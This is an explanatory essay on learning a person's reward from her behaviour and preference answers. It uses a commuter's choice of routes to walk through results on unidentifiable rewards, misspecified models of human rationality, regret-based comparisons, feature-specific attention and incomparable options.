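What a learner infers about the commuter's reward depends on its model of how she turns preferences into behaviour. Most methods assume either that she is optimal or that she makes mistakes, with worse choices exponentially less likely. These assumptions don't come from observing her, and some are false of real people.

### One commuter, four explanations

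Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about how people choose. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. A reward and planner fit the person if together they produce the observed policy. They suppose the learner already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help it.

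Every reward then fits, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. Suppose the commuter takes A while the bridge is open and B when it is closed. All four of these pairs predict exactly that:

| How she chooses | Her reward for A, B and C | What serves her best while the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best open route | 1, 0.9, 0 | A |
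| Takes the worst open route | −1, −0.9, 0 | C |
| Takes A if it is open and otherwise B, whatever she wants | 0, 0, 0 | Any route |
| Takes the route with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whichever route she takes, 0 for the others | Whatever she does already |

The second row reverses the sign of the reward and makes the commuter pick the worst option, so the two reversals cancel out. The same double reversal works on any pair, including one with a realistic list of human biases.

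This ambiguity is worse than the one between rewards 1 and 2, because closing the bridge doesn't resolve it. Watching the commuter in more situations gives the learner a longer policy, but all four explanations can be extended to cover it. Even taking A while the bridge is open is no longer safe, since A is the worst route under the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward is at least half the maximum. With two routes and rewards between −1 and 1, the maximum is 2, and even choosing by coin toss can lose 1 on average.

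### Why simplicity does not help

When too many hypotheses fit the data, researchers usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails to single out the first row of the table, even though most of the table looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

A short program can recover the policy by applying a planner to a reward, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the pairs in the last two rows contain little more than the policy. The third row adds a reward of zero, and the fourth adds a rule that gives 1 to whatever the policy does, so both are within a few lines of code of the simplest possible pair. The second row is about as complex as the first, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

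The two minus signs make the second row less probable only if they make its program longer. If they add ten bits, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, the first row is about a thousand times as probable as the second. But they may not add any. Suppose the shortest program for the commuter calculates how many minutes each route takes and picks the smallest number. Without any added bits, the same program describes a commuter who treats the minutes as a penalty and wants to arrive early, and one who treats them as a reward, loves sitting in traffic, and chooses the wrong route every morning.

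Armstrong and Mindermann also think the true pair is much more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include the size of this effect for each good. They offer the claim about complexity only as a conjecture, but their result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it.

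Which pair of planner and reward is simplest depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. The rule of choosing the simplest pair still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the trivial pairs, but it would admit mixtures that explain some situations in one trivial way and the rest in another.

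A learner might do better if it could see how a person makes decisions. In one example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Seeing Alice's mental algorithm would reveal which reward she has, but only if we knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and that interpretation would be another assumption.

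### Whether answers escape the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann write about behaviour in general, which includes answering questions. If the commuter says that B is better than C, she may be naming the better route, or she may have the reversed reward and be naming the worse one. She may also answer "B" to every question. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the planner that produces her answers can be reversed as easily as the one that produces her driving.

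A learner can rule out the reversed reward by assuming that people name the better option more than half the time. This assumption is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry model, which also specifies how often people err at each difference in value, but it is still enough to rank the routes, given enough independent answers. If the commuter were right only 55 per cent of the time, the majority of about 270 answers would be right with 95 per cent probability. If the assumption also holds for gambles, the learner can find out how large the differences in value are.

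This is the natural reply to the impossibility result, and Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree with it. They hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will let a learner infer the rest from data. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they are irrational, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

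Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is decisive against a learner that tries to infer both the reward and the planner from behaviour alone. It has less force against the methods in use, which all assume something about the planner and need those assumptions to be close enough to the truth. It is plausible that people choose a good road over a bad one more than half the time. It is less certain that they judge their own values that reliably, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of the questions can change the answers.

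### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model of the expert can be before the inferred reward is also wrong. They derive exact conditions for three standard models: the optimal expert, the Boltzmann-rational expert and the maximum causal entropy expert. They don't expect anyone to find a model without errors, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

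Some errors in the assumed model of the human are harmless for some uses of the learned reward. Suppose the true rewards for routes A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the turning for C comes just before the bridge, so the commuter sometimes takes it by accident. In a hundred mornings, she takes A 89 times, B once and C ten times. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 5 concludes that C is worth 0.46 more than B. The learner still takes A while the bridge is open, so the error does no harm then, but when the bridge closes it takes C and gets 0.9 less reward than it would from B.

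The second result holds quite generally. The Boltzmann-rational formula gives the highest value in each state to the action the expert takes most often. If that action is optimal, the learner behaves optimally in the expert's environment, even if the formula describes the expert's mistakes badly. The mistakes matter when the learner uses them to rank the other actions. The view that mistakes reveal the reward is therefore the most vulnerable to errors in the formula, because it relies on rare events whose causes the learner can't see.

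A small error in the assumed discount can do more damage. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward twenty steps later. The later reward must be worth 8.2, but a learner that assumes γ = 0.95 infers that it is worth only 2.8. If the learner must then choose between this reward and one of 5, both available immediately, it takes the 5 and loses 3.2. For many people, no value of γ would be right. Skalse and Abate cite a large literature in which people discount *hyperbolically*, discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future.

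Learning from gambles also assumes that people choose by expected value, which they don't always do. Suppose the commuter treats a 50 per cent chance that the bridge is open as if it were 40 per cent. If B is worth 0.4 to her, she will be indifferent between B and the bridge when the chance is 50 per cent, so the learner will value B at 0.5. Closing roads and asking about gambles both remove the need for the commuter to make mistakes, but neither prevents this error.

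Experiments confirm the problem but don't show that it is hopeless. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues found that the results can be catastrophic when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data instead of assuming it, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

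### Summed reward or regret

Comparisons can also mislead the learner, even when people answer honestly, if people judge behaviour by a different standard than the learner assumes. Most methods assume that people judge a short clip of behaviour by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge it by *regret*, the amount of return lost by making the decisions in the clip instead of optimal ones.

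For example, a delivery van might get a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, with no discounting. In both clips it starts five steps from its destination and drives for two steps, towards the destination in the first clip and away from it in the second. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model predicts a tie. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because it leaves the van seven steps away instead of three. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

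One of Knox and colleagues' examples shows how much depends on which model is right. A safe action brings 0, while a risky one brings either 11 or −10, with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is optimal. If the win were worth 9 instead of 11, it would be worth −0.5, and the safe action would be optimal. An expert who never makes a mistake would rank the three possible clips as follows:

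| Win is worth | Ranking by summed reward | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Risk and win, safe, risk and lose | Both risky clips tie, ahead of safe |
| 9 | Risk and win, safe, risk and lose | Safe, ahead of both risky clips, which tie |

Answers based on regret show which action is best, but answers based on summed reward can't, because they are the same in both cases. The half-open bridge example has the same problem.

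Now suppose that the win is worth 11 and people judge by regret, but the learner assumes that they judge by summed reward. People prefer taking the risk and losing to playing safe, because taking the risk was the right decision. The learner therefore infers that losing is worth more than 0 and exactly as much as winning. It still makes the right choice while the odds stay the same. But if the chance of winning drops to 10 per cent, it keeps taking the risk and loses 7.9 on average each time.

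Summed reward has another weakness, which noise in the answers doesn't fix. Adding 2 to the reward of every step would give the van an incentive never to arrive, but comparisons between two-step clips wouldn't reveal the change because it adds 4 to the sum of each clip. Clips of different lengths would reveal it, but Knox and colleagues consider clips of equal length, as is common in practice.

They prove that if a person compares clips by regret, unlimited answers always determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The exact form of the noise doesn't matter, as long as the clip with lower regret wins more than half the time and clips with equal regret each win half the time. No clip wins more than half the time against one with zero regret, and clips with zero regret contain only optimal actions, so the answers reveal which actions are optimal in every state. The guarantee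 covers only optimal behaviour in the same environment, so it doesn't apply to a learner that has to act after the bridge closes.

To see which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants online to judge clips of a van on a grid of 100 squares. The van gained $50 by reaching its destination and lost $50 by hitting a sheep, with smaller costs for different road surfaces. Participants first learned the payoffs and practised driving. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. Excluding people because they preferred hitting a sheep relies on a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, which was safe here because the researchers had set the reward themselves.

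The regret model predicted people's answers better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 on answers not used for fitting. A coin toss would score 0.69. The two models gave people's answers probabilities of roughly 57 and 54 per cent, so neither describes people very precisely. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when about 20 to 90 answers were used, but both models always did with about 180 or more. Some of these answers came from a second round of questions designed to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

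The van's moves had no random effects, so the study didn't test whether people would prefer an unlucky good decision to a lucky bad one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that the instructions influence which they choose. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. A learner can avoid the issue when actions have no random effects and both clips show complete trips from the same starting point, as in the commuter's choice among A, B and C, because the two models then make identical predictions.

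### Features that are hard to show

The standard noisy-expert model gives a person a single β, which assumes she takes equal care over every aspect of a task. Merker, Walker and Bobu describe a counterexample in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or couldn't attend to everything at once.

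They give each feature of the task its own βᵢ. The probability of a trajectory τ is then

$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in the trajectory and θᵢ is its weight in her reward. If βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. Even when βᵢ isn't 0, the demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. With a separate unknown β for each feature, a learner therefore can't even find the relative sizes of the weights.

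Merker and colleagues' robot first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It judges what counts as a lot by comparing the demonstrations with those of simulated people who either pursue or ignore a feature. A language model removes features that probably have nothing to do with the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it estimates the reward, it assumes a high β for this distance in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old, and the reverse for the other features.

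A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. When one feature was missing, the robot recovered the reward better by asking about the features it had detected as missing than by asking about random ones. When two were missing, the advantage depended on which two. The simulated people followed the same formula that the robot assumed, so the test favoured the method.

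Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected feature. On a scale where 1 is the whole range between the worst and the best trajectories, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They made it worse by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned, and by 0.018 when it asked without guidance.

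The difference is statistically clear but small, and most of it seems to come from the estimation. Only the demonstrations that followed an explanation had a separate β for the named feature, and without it the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. The explanation was still useful because it gave a reason to assume that people were attending to the laptop. Participants mostly said that they had emphasised the feature the robot named, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem. They didn't find the task less demanding with an explanation, and as many preferred watching the robot as hearing an explanation.

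The study only partly answers the original question. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot can detect neglect in real people. The researchers had also told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all. That question would be about the reward itself, and answering it would take less effort than giving another demonstration.

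### Options that nobody can rank

All these models assume that a single number measures how good an option is. But the commuter may care about both speed and safety, and may find that B is faster, C is safer, and neither is better overall. If a learner makes her choose, she may pick each about half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model will assign them equal values. They aren't equal in the usual sense. If they were, a new road one minute faster than B and just as safe would be better than C, but she may still be unable to rank that road against C.

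In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (July 2026) proposed letting the expert answer "incomparable" as well as "first", "second" or "equal". They treat "incomparable" answers as evidence that two of the expert's objectives conflict, whereas researchers often discard them as a sign of confusion.

In their model, each option has one value for each objective. A clear preference becomes more likely as the total advantage over all objectives grows, and the answer "incomparable" becomes more likely as the advantages become more uneven. Suppose route B is better than route C by 2 in speed and worse by 2 in safety. With one plausible setting of the model's parameters, the commuter answers "incomparable" 57 per cent of the time and names each route 14 per cent of the time. If B were better by 2 on both, she would name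 B 77 per cent of the time.

The fourth answer gives the learner more information, but the learner also has more to infer. Drago and colleagues prove that unlimited answers to sufficiently varied comparisons determine the sum of the objectives for every option, up to the usual constant. The answers determine the conflict between the objectives only up to its scale. With two objectives, they also don't determine which is which, so the learner may infer that B and C involve a trade-off without identifying B as the fast one. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers.

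A learner that maximises the sum is unaffected by this. With two objectives, it can also try other weightings, and it will never choose a policy that some other policy beats on both. The guarantee is weaker for three objectives and, according to Drago and colleagues, vacuous for more than three. Their results are theoretical, illustrated with a small grid world, so they don't show whether people use the fourth answer as the model expects. The model assumes that "incomparable" always means a conflict of objectives. If the commuter says it because she has never driven C, the learner will infer a conflict that doesn't exist.
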